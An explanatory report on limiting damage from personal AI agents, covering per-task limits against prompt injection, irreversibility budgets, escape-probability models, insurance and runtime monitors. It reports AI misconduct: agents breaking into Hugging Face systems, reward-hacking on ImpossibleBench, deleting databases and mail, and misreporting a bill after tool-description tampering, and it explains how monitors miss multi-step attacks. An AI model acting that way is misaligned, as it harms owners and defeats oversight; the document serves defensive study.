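Someone still has to choose the limits, and an owner is unlikely to work out how many tool calls it should take to book a dentist appointment. The right number is also different for a tax return. RATION, which researchers at Purdue University and the AI search company Perplexity published in October 2026, sets the limits separately for each task. It assumes that the owner's request is honest but that anything the agent reads afterwards may be deceptive.

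Before the task starts, a language model called the Provisioner reads the request and writes down the limits it contains. These can fix a value ("send it to Alice"), cap a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails). The Provisioner must not add limits that the owner did not state. If its output is still malformed after one retry, the task runs without these limits.

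In most requests, the user doesn't say how much work the job should take, so RATION gets further limits from past runs. It sorts earlier requests into categories, such as scheduling or payments, and the Provisioner picks the category that fits the new one. The agent may then use only the tools that appeared in past runs of that category. RATION also sets thresholds for the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact somebody outside, and the amount of text the model processes.

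Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. With fewer than 20 past runs, it is the highest value seen. When a request fits no category, the agent can use every tool and gets the loosest thresholds of any category, so unfamiliar tasks have the weakest limits.

During the task, a monitor checks every tool call before it takes effect. The monitor is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so planted text can't change how it works. It blocks any call that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the monitor holds it and sends the agent instructions to reread the request and propose the call again if it is necessary.

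After each such intervention, the threshold rises to 1.5 times its previous value. If it starts at 8 calls, it becomes 12, then 18, then 27. An agent that continues each time would meet only 12 interventions on its way to 1,000 calls. The threshold therefore gives the model repeated chances to stop, but doesn't enforce a limit in the sense used so far. This is useful if the model has merely drifted from its task, but not much use if an injection has led it to treat the calls as necessary.

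Leniency makes sense because about one legitimate run in twenty will exceed a 95th-percentile threshold, and a hard stop would end all of those runs. Du and colleagues suggest that a product used by people could ask the user instead. If the owner is asleep, the threshold would then act as a hard limit until morning, unless the owner has turned such questions off.

### How well RATION worked

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks. The hardest was DTap, which covers 14 areas of work and uses attacks refined by another AI agent. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the user's tasks the agent completed.

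| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without → with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION is impressive mainly for how little it reduced the agent's usefulness on DTap. Tool Filter, a competing defense that fixes the agent's tools before it starts, let through only 11.2% of the DTap attacks, but the agent then completed just 27.3% of its tasks under attack. On AgentDyn with no attack, usefulness fell five points with RATION, well within the margin of error.

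The near-zero attack rates need more caution, because on AgentDyn and AgentDojo RATION fixed a weakness that a newer model hardly had. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap but on the older GPT-4.1 for the other three benchmarks. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 partly because GPT-5.4 already resisted nearly every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without any defence, which left nothing to measure.

The researchers also switched on RATION's controls one at a time, on AgentDyn and the telecom part of DTap. These tests show how much of the protection comes from counting.

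| Controls switched on | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| + limits on totals, from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| + list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| + thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from limits on single actions, such as fixing the recipient of an email, which belong as much to the permissions approach as to rate limits and budgets. Caps on totals helped considerably on AgentDyn but little on the telecom tasks. Thresholds from past runs were added last and stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. The order partly explains these differences, because a control added later gets credit only for attacks that the earlier ones missed. Still, the headline results support reading the owner's request closely more than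 they support counting calls.

Counting may matter more when there is no attacker. In another test, a web page the agent needed was missing, and unprotected agents often searched parts of the site that nobody had asked them to open. They did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs. The best rival defence reduced this to 25.0%, and RATION reduced it to zero. With only 12 tasks, however, zero failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

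In one DTap setup, which ran OpenClaw on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, RATION cut the attack success rate from 29.2% to 8.3% in travel tasks and from 16.2% to 2.9% in finance tasks, but only from 45.8% to 32.8% in medical tasks.

Attackers who know the defence succeed more often. With up to 200 attempts per task and feedback on each, an automated attacker raised its success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to 15.7%. All of its successes came from tampering with the tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. In one of these attacks, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89, as asked, but told the user it was $80. A limit on tool calls could not prevent this, because every call was correct.

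A new owner has no past runs from which to set thresholds and tool lists, so the researchers tried using artificial requests instead. The attack rates hardly changed, but on Agent Security Bench the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A company with many customers could pool their logs, though a household's habits may differ from the average.

### The irreversibility budget

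RATION counts calls, so archiving a newsletter adds as much to the count as deleting the only copy of a contract. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead proposes a budget that each action draws on in proportion to its residual loss, the loss that can't be recovered.

The residual loss is uncertain at decision time, so the software deducts a high quantile of it from the budget, such as the 95% quantile. In Mohammadi's simulation of business purchases, a buyer recovers 75% of the price on average, so the average loss is 25% of the price, while the 95% quantile is 52%. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, although the expected loss is $3,750.

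The agent must not decide how much each action counts against its budget, because a hijacked agent would call everything refundable. A separate program identifies the type of each action from the tool the agent uses and the request it makes. If the program can't identify the type, it deducts the largest amount set for any type that might fit.

The budget also has to hold when several agents spend at once. Suppose $50 is left and two assistants each want to buy something with a charge of $40. If both check the balance before either has paid, both go ahead, and the owner is $30 over budget. The irreversibility budget avoids this by reserving each charge first, which makes that amount unavailable to other agents. The software then confirms the charge if the action succeeds, or cancels it and returns the amount if the action fails. A successful refund also returns part of the budget.

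Budgets can be nested, with one for each agent, one for each job and one for the whole organisation. Before an action with charge c, the software checks that

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

holds for every budget B that the action falls under. If one of them fails, it denies the action. Otherwise it reserves c in all of them, in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

Suppose a household's assistants share a weekly budget of $300 for money that can't be recovered. One of them books a $400 hotel room, which a $300 cap on prices would have refused, but the room can be cancelled for $20, so only $20 counts against the budget. Another buys a non-refundable flight for $250. The total is now $270, so the software refuses a non-refundable $60 concert ticket, even though it's much cheaper than the hotel.

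### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi tested the budget in a simulation with 50 purchasing agents in one company. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to its own rate limit, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a day. Normally the agents buy occasionally and independently. Then a supplier's price alert reaches all of them. Buying is a reasonable response for each agent, and for 50 ticks (the simulation's time steps) each is a hundred times as likely to order.

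With only the per-agent limits, the company went over its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the shared budget it never did, and losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance, because a full budget charges 52% of the price while the average loss is 25% (25/52 = 0.48).

Without a shared budget, the overdraw grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Ten agents stayed within the company's tolerance, 200 reached 9.7 times the tolerance, and 1,000 reached 48 times. If the tolerance stays fixed while the number of agents grows, limits on each agent will eventually fail.

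Attackers can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. In the simulation, attackers who controlled some of the agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces that were each below the cap. The per-agent limits let all of it through, which took losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 regardless of the size of the pieces, because payments are charged against it by amount, not number. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

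A simpler alternative is a circuit breaker that shuts down all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 ticks, they ended at 2.2 times, only slightly better than the 2.4 times with no shared control. The delay was as long as the burst of orders, so nearly all the orders had gone through by the time the breaker tripped. A personal agent can finish a burst of orders in minutes, so a breaker that relies on the bank statement would trip too late to help.

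The budget also held up legitimate orders. It let all the normal orders through before the alert but only 14% of those in the burst, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait until the budget was refilled. Doubling the budget eased these restrictions, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. Letting a person approve a limited number of extra orders worked better. It restored 93% of the later business and added $75,000 of exposure that somebody had knowingly accepted.

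Budget resets are still a weakness because each period begins with a new allowance. An attacker who spread a theft over three periods got 72% of it through.

### When the charges are wrong

The budget guarantees that total charges stay below B, but losses can still exceed B. Mohammadi makes this distinction and tests what happens when the charges are wrong.

Charging too little against the budget is more dangerous than charging too much. At half the correct charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and the accounts didn't show it. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed spending went through. That is too little to be useful, but someone will complain, so the error will be noticed. When attackers got their transfers charged as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

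It is harder to bound the damage when one event makes many actions worse at once. If every agent buys from the same supplier and it fails, no one gets a refund. The simulation modelled this as a fall in average recovery from 75% to 25% during the burst. The average loss rose to 75% of the price while the charge stayed at 52%, so each dollar charged corresponded to about $1.44 of loss. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the budget showed no overdraw. Raising the charge during the burst worked only with almost instant detection. With a delay of five ticks, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten ticks was no better than no detection.

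Whether agents act together like this is partly an empirical question. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. In AgentDojo, one planted instruction led to the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were doing different tasks. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which action an agent took. These agents worked separately in simulated environments, and the study grouped their runs afterwards. The runs are fair evidence that agents in the same situation tend to do the same thing, but they don't show whether refunds fail at the same time. The prices in the simulation were also built in, so it shows what a budget does with given prices, but not whether anyone can find the right ones.

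### One owner with several agents

One person with three assistants faces a similar risk to the company's, on a smaller scale. An owner who gives a dot, Gemini and Muse a limit of $200 each has accepted a loss of up to $600. The assistants may well read the same mailbox, so one email can set off all three. If an airline cancels a flight, each assistant may buy a new ticket. Each may also act on the same instruction planted in an email.

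An owner with only three assistants can easily set a total budget and divide it among them, which a company with a thousand agents can't do. For instance, three limits of $65 keep the total just under $200. Some of the budget may go unused, because one assistant can run out while the others have money left, but this method needs no shared software. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain passes a budget down from agent to agent, which doesn't help here because the three assistants don't delegate to each other and their calls don't all go through a common gateway.

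A shared budget has to be enforced at a point that every assistant must go through. For money, this can be a prepaid card with $200 on it, provided it is the only card the assistants can use. The card counts the full price of a purchase, not the loss after a refund, so it will decline a refundable hotel booking that costs more than the balance. But nobody has to estimate refunds, and the limit doesn't depend on an assistant getting prices right.

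A prepaid card can cap the money an agent loses, but there is no equivalent for the harm done by messages or shared documents. Mohammadi notes that leaked data and damaged reputations are hard to convert into a common unit with money, and allows for a separate budget for each. An owner could, for example, allow $200 of spending, ten messages to strangers and no newly shared folders. These limits are usable, but the message limit doesn't measure how much damage ten messages could do.

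Charging each message to the budget at a quantile of its possible loss can badly understate the risk. Suppose each message has a 4% chance of costing the owner $1,000 and is otherwise harmless. The 95% charge is zero because 96% of messages cause no loss. A hundred such messages would use none of the budget but lose the owner $4,000 on average. Mohammadi acknowledges that quantiles don't add up properly and points to expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, as a measure that does. The average loss over the worst 5% of cases is $800, so a $4,000 budget would stop the agent after five messages. Both charges depend on the 4% estimate, and an owner who guessed 0.4% would have charged $80 a message under expected shortfall and let fifty go out.

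## Estimating the probability and the expected loss

An owner can withdraw a permission or cap a total without knowing how often the agent goes wrong. But they need to estimate that probability to count the possible loss from each message, or to decide whether to use the agent at all.

### What a ceiling leaves out

Suppose an agent saves its owner $40 worth of time a week, and the most it could cost them is $5,000. If it causes that loss once in 20 weeks, it costs $250 a week on average and isn't worth having. If it causes the same loss once in 20 years, it costs less than $5 a week and is well worth keeping. Drivers make the same judgment on every trip. They could cause millions of dollars' worth of damage, but they drive anyway because it's unlikely.

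The worst-case loss is also a poor guide to which safeguard to buy. If one safeguard catches half of an agent's wrong messages and another catches nine in ten, the most an agent could lose in a night is the same with either, because every wrong message might still get through, but their expected losses differ.

### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

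E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity when there is harm.

The middle factor is the useful addition, because most work on AI risk concentrates on making failures rarer. Srivastava and Sah show that if carrying out a failed output always does harm, this factor equals the probability that the system carries one out. An owner could estimate it for a personal agent by measuring the fraction of the wrong messages it drafted that were sent.

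Suppose an agent drafts 30 messages a day and gets 1% of them wrong. The owner checks a few, so 80% of the wrong ones go out, at an average cost of $20 each. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.16 per message, or $4.80 a day. If the owner starts reviewing every message to a stranger and the share of wrong messages that go out falls to 30%, the loss falls to $1.80 a day. That saves $3 a day, which pays for six minutes of reviewing if the owner values their time at $30 an hour. Without the extra reviewing, a model that made half as many errors would save $2.40 a day. Srivastava and Sah add the expected loss to the costs of automation and oversight, and look for the level of automation that minimises the total.

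The formula holds only if P(F) doesn't depend on the level of automation, which is doubtful for a personal agent. An owner who stops checking will probably also give the agent harder jobs, and an attacker has more to gain from an agent that nobody supervises. The formula also covers only a single decision. An agent that is out of control makes thousands of them, so the severity has to be the total loss from the whole episode, up to the point where the agent actually stops.

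### What one disaster can and can't tell

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012 the firm installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before people halted the system. Srivastava and Sah put the probability that a failure becomes harm at 0.9, because the trading was almost fully automatic, and the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million. Solving $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million gives a failure probability, P(F), of about 0.98.

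A failure probability of 0.98 can't be right, because it would mean that 49 out of 50 software installations at Knight went wrong. The left side of the formula is an average over all installations, including the harmless ones, while $440 million is the loss from a single failed one. Estimating the real probability requires knowing how many installations went well. If 499 went well and one failed, the probability was 0.2%, and the expected loss per installation was about $0.9 million.

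They then estimate what Knight would have lost with a halt after five minutes and human approval for unusual orders. They assume that the probability of harm would have fallen to 0.15, so the expected loss would have been 0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million, or about $74 million. They don't derive the 0.15 from the five-minute limit. Knight lost about $9.8 million a minute on average, so at a constant rate, five minutes would have cost about $49 million. The constant rate is also an assumption, but this estimate at least accounts for how long the system runs before the halt. It also lowers the size of the loss rather than its probability, which fits better because stopping a runaway system early makes the harm smaller but does little to make it less likely.

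The choice of safeguard depends on how much loss a halt would leave. Srivastava and Sah estimate that better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million, assuming that it reduced the failure probability from 0.98 to 0.1. Testing looks much better than a halt that leaves $74 million, but about the same as one that leaves $49 million. If the failure probability was actually 0.2%, changing it to 0.1 (10%) would be an increase. They call the case illustrative and leave the empirical work for later. The decomposition is valid, but the Knight figures are not evidence for any of the numbers used in it.

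### Retries and the chance of escape

A single failure probability also doesn't account for agents trying again when something doesn't work. An agent that can't log in may look for another password, and each new attempt is another chance to do something the owner never allowed.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models a task as a series of attempts, where an attempt is a fixed unit such as one tool call. Each attempt has one of four outcomes:

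- The agent completes the task within its permitted scope.
- It stops safely, by reporting that the task is impossible or by handing it to a person.
- It escapes its scope, which means that an action takes effect outside what the operator allowed.
- It continues to the next attempt.

Let s, g and e be the probabilities of completion, safe stop and escape on an attempt, given that the run is still going. A monitor that ends runs adds a fourth way to finish, with probability d. Their sum, h = s + g + e + d, is the probability that the run ends on that attempt. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

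F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The term (1 − h)^K is the chance that the run is still going after K attempts, so the bracket is the chance that it has ended, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. However many attempts the agent gets, the chance of escape never exceeds e/h. If the owner tolerates a chance ε that is at least e/h, no cap on attempts is necessary. Otherwise the largest safe budget is

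K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 0.05 chance of completing the task, a 0.02 chance of stopping safely and a 0.001 chance of escaping, and that the owner tolerates a 1% chance of escape per task. Then h = 0.071, and the formula gives 16.8, so the owner can allow 16 attempts. The table compares this with a task that can't be completed, and with a monitor that stops 3% of the remaining runs at each attempt. The chance of escape per attempt is 0.001 in every case.

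| Situation | Chance of escape with no cap | Most attempts for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 1.4% | 16 |
| Ordinary task, with monitor | 0.99% | No cap needed |
| Impossible task | 4.8% | 11 |
| Impossible task, with monitor | 2.0% | 13 |
| Impossible task, no monitor, agent never gives up | 100% | 10 |

The monitor removes the need for a cap on ordinary tasks, but the agent completes fewer of them. It eventually completes 70% of its tasks with neither safeguard, 49% with the cap of 16, and 50% with the monitor. This monitor stops good runs as readily as bad ones, and one that could tell them apart would let the agent complete more tasks. A monitor that only keeps a record doesn't change the chance of escape.

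The tolerance is also per task. An agent that does five tasks a night, each with a 1% chance of escape, has a 78% chance of at least one escape in 30 nights if the tasks are independent.

The rows on impossible tasks are the most practical part of the model. In the model, an agent that can't complete its task and never gives up eventually escapes, and some evidence suggests that real agents are more likely to misbehave on impossible tasks. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation set up an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is a ratio between tasks, so it can't supply a value for e. In ImpossibleBench,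 a set of coding tasks that can't be passed honestly, letting the model GPT-5 flag a task for a human reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Bouke considers this consistent with more safe stopping, but notes that the extra option may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

The probability of escape also has two parts: the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and the chance that its environment allows the attempt to succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment allowed about half of the attempts. Removing a permission makes an attempt less likely to succeed but doesn't change how likely the agent is to make one.

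Real probabilities are unlikely to stay constant. An agent may become more inventive after a refusal, or behave differently when it knows its attempts are running out. In either case, a budget calculated from one set of runs doesn't apply to another. The model also doesn't count harm done within the agent's scope, such as an embarrassing message to a contact it is allowed to write to. And it doesn't include severity, so to get an expected loss, the owner has to multiply the probability of escape by the damage an escape would do.

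The probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.001 above are invented, because nobody has published real values for a personal agent. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026, and none recorded all the data needed for the model. Seventy-nine didn't separate running out of attempts from failing, only 26 counted a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 90 didn't report whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluations measured attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes of elapsed time. Bouke chose the questions to suit his own model, and a second reader agreed with only 50–80% of the detailed answers in a sample. But even after he resolved every doubtful answer in an evaluation's favour, no evaluation with step-by-step records met all the conditions.

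### What clean nights prove

Most owners will have simpler evidence, a run of nights on which nothing went wrong. If an agent fails with probability p each night, independently, the chance of n clean nights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make the clean record even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

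After 30 clean nights, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10% a night. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next 30 nights would be about 95%. The owner would need about 3,000 clean nights, or more than eight years, to lower the upper bound to one in a thousand.

The 10% is an upper bound, so using it to calculate the expected loss would usually overstate the loss. Using the observed rate of zero would understate it. One compromise is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the trial begins. After 30 clean nights, the chance of a failure on the next night is 1 in 32, or about 3%, and the chance of at least one in the next 30 nights is 49%. An owner with good reason to trust the agent from the start would get lower figures, but they would reflect that trust more than the 30 nights.

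A maker can collect nights much faster, because 3,000 owners produce 3,000 of them in one night. This helps only if the agents fail independently. A faulty update would reach all the agents together, and their clean record from before the update would not predict how they behaved after it. Clean nights also prove little about attacks if no attacker wrote to the owner during the trial. The trial also has to resemble the real job. The agent that deleted its owner's mail in February 2026 had done well in a trial, but that performance didn't carry over to the real inbox.

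### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms require an agent to succeed at several steps in a row. To steal money through a mailbox, for example, a hijacked agent might have to find a password-reset link, get into the account, add a payee and make the transfer. A tester can start the agent at each of these four steps and see whether it completes that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. The paper covers dangerous tasks in general, such as an agent acquiring its own computing resources, but the same mathematics applies here.

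The number of attempts an agent can make before the risk becomes too high depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose a chain has four steps, the agent failed ten tests at each step, and the tester wants to be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the whole chain is at most 1%. The agent can then make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already passed.

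The gap depends on whether the agent keeps its progress between attempts. The ten failures at each step are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% per step. An agent that always starts again needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00006 on any given start, so it can start many times before its total probability of success reaches 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, across all its attempts. A personal agent with a lasting memory or a saved login is closer to this second kind. Wiping its session between tasks makes it more like the first, but also makes it more forgetful.

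Both answers assume that, whatever happened earlier, each step's chance of success is no higher than the rate measured in the tests. The tests can't check this, and a cap on the average success rate isn't enough. Suppose 9% of attackers know a wording that works on this agent every time, and the rest know none that works. Each step then succeeds in 9% of tests from a fresh start, but the whole chain of four steps also succeeds 9% of the time, because an attacker who passes the first step passes them all.

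The effect of changing a safeguard is also hard to predict, because existing logs show how the agent behaved without the change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such logs can predict the effect of a new gate that blocks risky tool calls. If the gate ends the run, the log is often enough, because everything up to the stop would have happened anyway, but it must show whether the harm came before or after the stop. Without this detail, the highest harm rate the researchers could not rule out rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

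If the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would do next. In a test with a command-line agent, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide on either of two such gates. Zhao and colleagues then reran only the blocked runs, starting from copies saved just before the refusal. This led to the same decisions as a live trial and took half as many calls to the agent. An owner at home has no such copies, but a maker could run this test before releasing a safeguard. The maker would then have a measurement instead of a guess like the one behind the 0.15 for Knight Capital. The prediction can still be wrong if somebody tells the agent about the gate, because the agent may then behave differently from the start.

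### How an insurer would set a price

Insurers have to estimate the expected loss, and they lose money if the estimate is too low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the premium on an AI agent. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts the result for the type of system, the sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses together, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price it.

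Suppose an agent does 2,000 tasks a year, one task in 1,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $40. The expected loss is $80 a year. If an insurer adds 25% for losses that strike many customers at once and wants a 10% margin, the premium is $80 × 1.25 / 0.9, or about $111.

Insurers normally estimate the probability of a loss from past claims. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. They propose testing a system under realistic conditions to estimate how often it fails, and hiring people to attack it to find out how bad a failure can get. Both kinds of test measure the particular system, whereas claims data would average over agents with very different safeguards. But the tests have the weaknesses already described, and severity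 is no easier to estimate than probability, since public records of AI incidents rarely include the cost in dollars.

Losses that occur together are the hardest to price. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

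### A price on every action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices each tool call instead of a yearly policy. Software outside the model compares each proposed action with a safe default, such as saving a draft for the owner to approve. It estimates how much more loss the action could cause than the default, adds a safety margin, and sets that amount aside from a fixed reserve. If the reserve is too small, the software carries out the safe default or asks a person. Mohammadi's irreversibility budget also reserves a charge before each action, but Chen adds a probability guarantee for the whole run.

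The guarantee divides a permitted error among the actions. Suppose the owner accepts a 5% chance that losses exceed the reserves at some point during 100 actions. Each action then gets an error of 0.05%, so its reserve must cover the loss in 99.95% of cases. The chance that at least one of the 100 reserves is too small can't exceed 100 × 0.05% = 5%, even if the losses are related. This stricter requirement fixes a flaw in charging at the 95% quantile, where a message with a 4% chance of costing $1,000 was free. Here it would need a reserve of the full $1,000.

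The guarantee depends on the 99.95% figure, which Chen assumes and has not yet checked against data. By the 3/n rule, checking it for one kind of action would take about 6,000 trials in which the reserve was never too small. Everyday actions might supply that many trials, but rare and expensive ones, such as cancelling a lease, would not.

Chen tried the method on four simulated settings, including airline bookings and a database. The reserve needed to let through half of the agents' consequential actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference, so each kind of work needs its own estimate. In a live test on a database, the method prevented all losses at a low budget with each of three models, though some models were more likely than others to keep proposing new actions after a refusal.

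For a personal agent, the exclusions matter more than these results. The method doesn't cover stolen data, and it puts an email to an outsider in the class Chen considers hardest to insure, because the sender alone can't undo a commitment to somebody else. The default for that class is to ask a person, which may not help when the owner is asleep.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, many business insurance policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard wording for much of the American market published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley has gone further by excluding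 any claim arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity".

It is less clear how much this has changed actual policies. US regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms that insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes the exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability cover. But an insurer may file a form without using it. AIG asked for permission to exclude AI but told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions, according to *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

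By contrast, cyber insurance policies now often name AI as covered. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that the limit for AI may be far below the policy's headline limit, for instance $500,000 in a $5 million policy, and that the wording usually assumes an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent used a valid credential to delete the databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Such a policy might not cover that loss because no one had broken in, and the same is true if a personal agent empties its owner's mailbox.

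Some new policies cover agents explicitly, with limits of up to $50 million. The insurer Cowbell plans to offer one to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The risks it covers are close to those that worry the owner of a personal agent. It applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data, and it may pay for misdirected transactions.

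All of these policies are for businesses, so they don't show how a home or personal policy would treat an agent. An owner should count the whole residual loss as their own unless an insurer has confirmed the cover in writing.

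## Bounding damage by detecting faults and stopping the agent

A cap of ten messages a night still lets a malfunctioning agent send ten harmful ones, and it blocks the eleventh message even when that message would be useful. Permissions can also block useful actions, since an agent that can't write to strangers can't reply to a new plumber. The owner has to set both limits before knowing what the agent will do. A monitor examines each action as it comes up, so it can stop a harmful message and let a useful one through.

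If a monitor can detect faults and stop the agent, the agent can keep broad access and stay nearly as useful to its owner, with a much shorter exposure window. For the agent that deletes 20 messages a minute, each worth at most $10, a monitor that halts it after 18 deletions lowers the maximum overnight damage from $96,000 to $180.

### Telling harmful actions from useful ones

The same action can be harmful or useful depending on whether the owner wanted it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors can tell the difference. It used 50 scenarios, each with one fixed action, such as a money transfer, and varied only the evidence of permission. Two versions of each scenario permitted the action and two forbade it, so a monitor that always allowed or always blocked the action would be wrong half the time.

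Two of the eight monitors made no mistakes on the 160 test cases, so a monitor can distinguish permitted from forbidden actions, at least when somebody has written down who may do what. Few owners have done that for their mailbox. The worst monitor, Qwen3Guard, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions because it screens for harmful content, not for permission.

A monitor that blocks many actions may still be a poor one. One small model blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of them only because the software couldn't read its answer, and it let through only ten of 80 permitted actions. When forced to answer in a fixed format, the model still blocked every forbidden action and let through 71 of the permitted ones. Adding a second monitor can also stop legitimate work. On 1,215 requests taken from public access-control examples, a second monitor corrected the first one's only wrong approval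 but blocked 171 more legitimate requests.

### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a set of fixed triggers. An ordinary program raises an alarm when the agent writes to a new recipient, deletes more than 50 messages in an hour or makes a payment at 3 a.m. Triggers are fast, and planted text can't override them. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor with nine fixed rules and a risk score that determines whether to block an action or ask for confirmation. It typically takes about 0.2 milliseconds per decision.

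A trigger responds to the form of an action, so it can confuse harmful and harmless actions that look alike. NEXUS reached an F1 score of 0.95 on a synthetic test but only 0.59 on AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless requests use the same tools. F1 combines missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

Rules that check one call at a time also miss harm that an attacker assembles from several ordinary calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of such attacks with a success rate above 90%. A monitor can check the whole sequence instead, but this tends to raise more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that formal monitors that check recorded sequences catch most attacks but flag 29.3% of harmless runs.

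A second language model can judge what an agent's action means. The version in *ORBIT* (2026) gives every message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.5 or more. It has no memory of earlier actions, so, like the triggers, it is weak against harm that builds up slowly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a more elaborate judge called auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the judge, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A quick first stage blocks actions when in doubt, and a slower second stage rechecks the actions flagged by the first. The second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but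 raises the share of real dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

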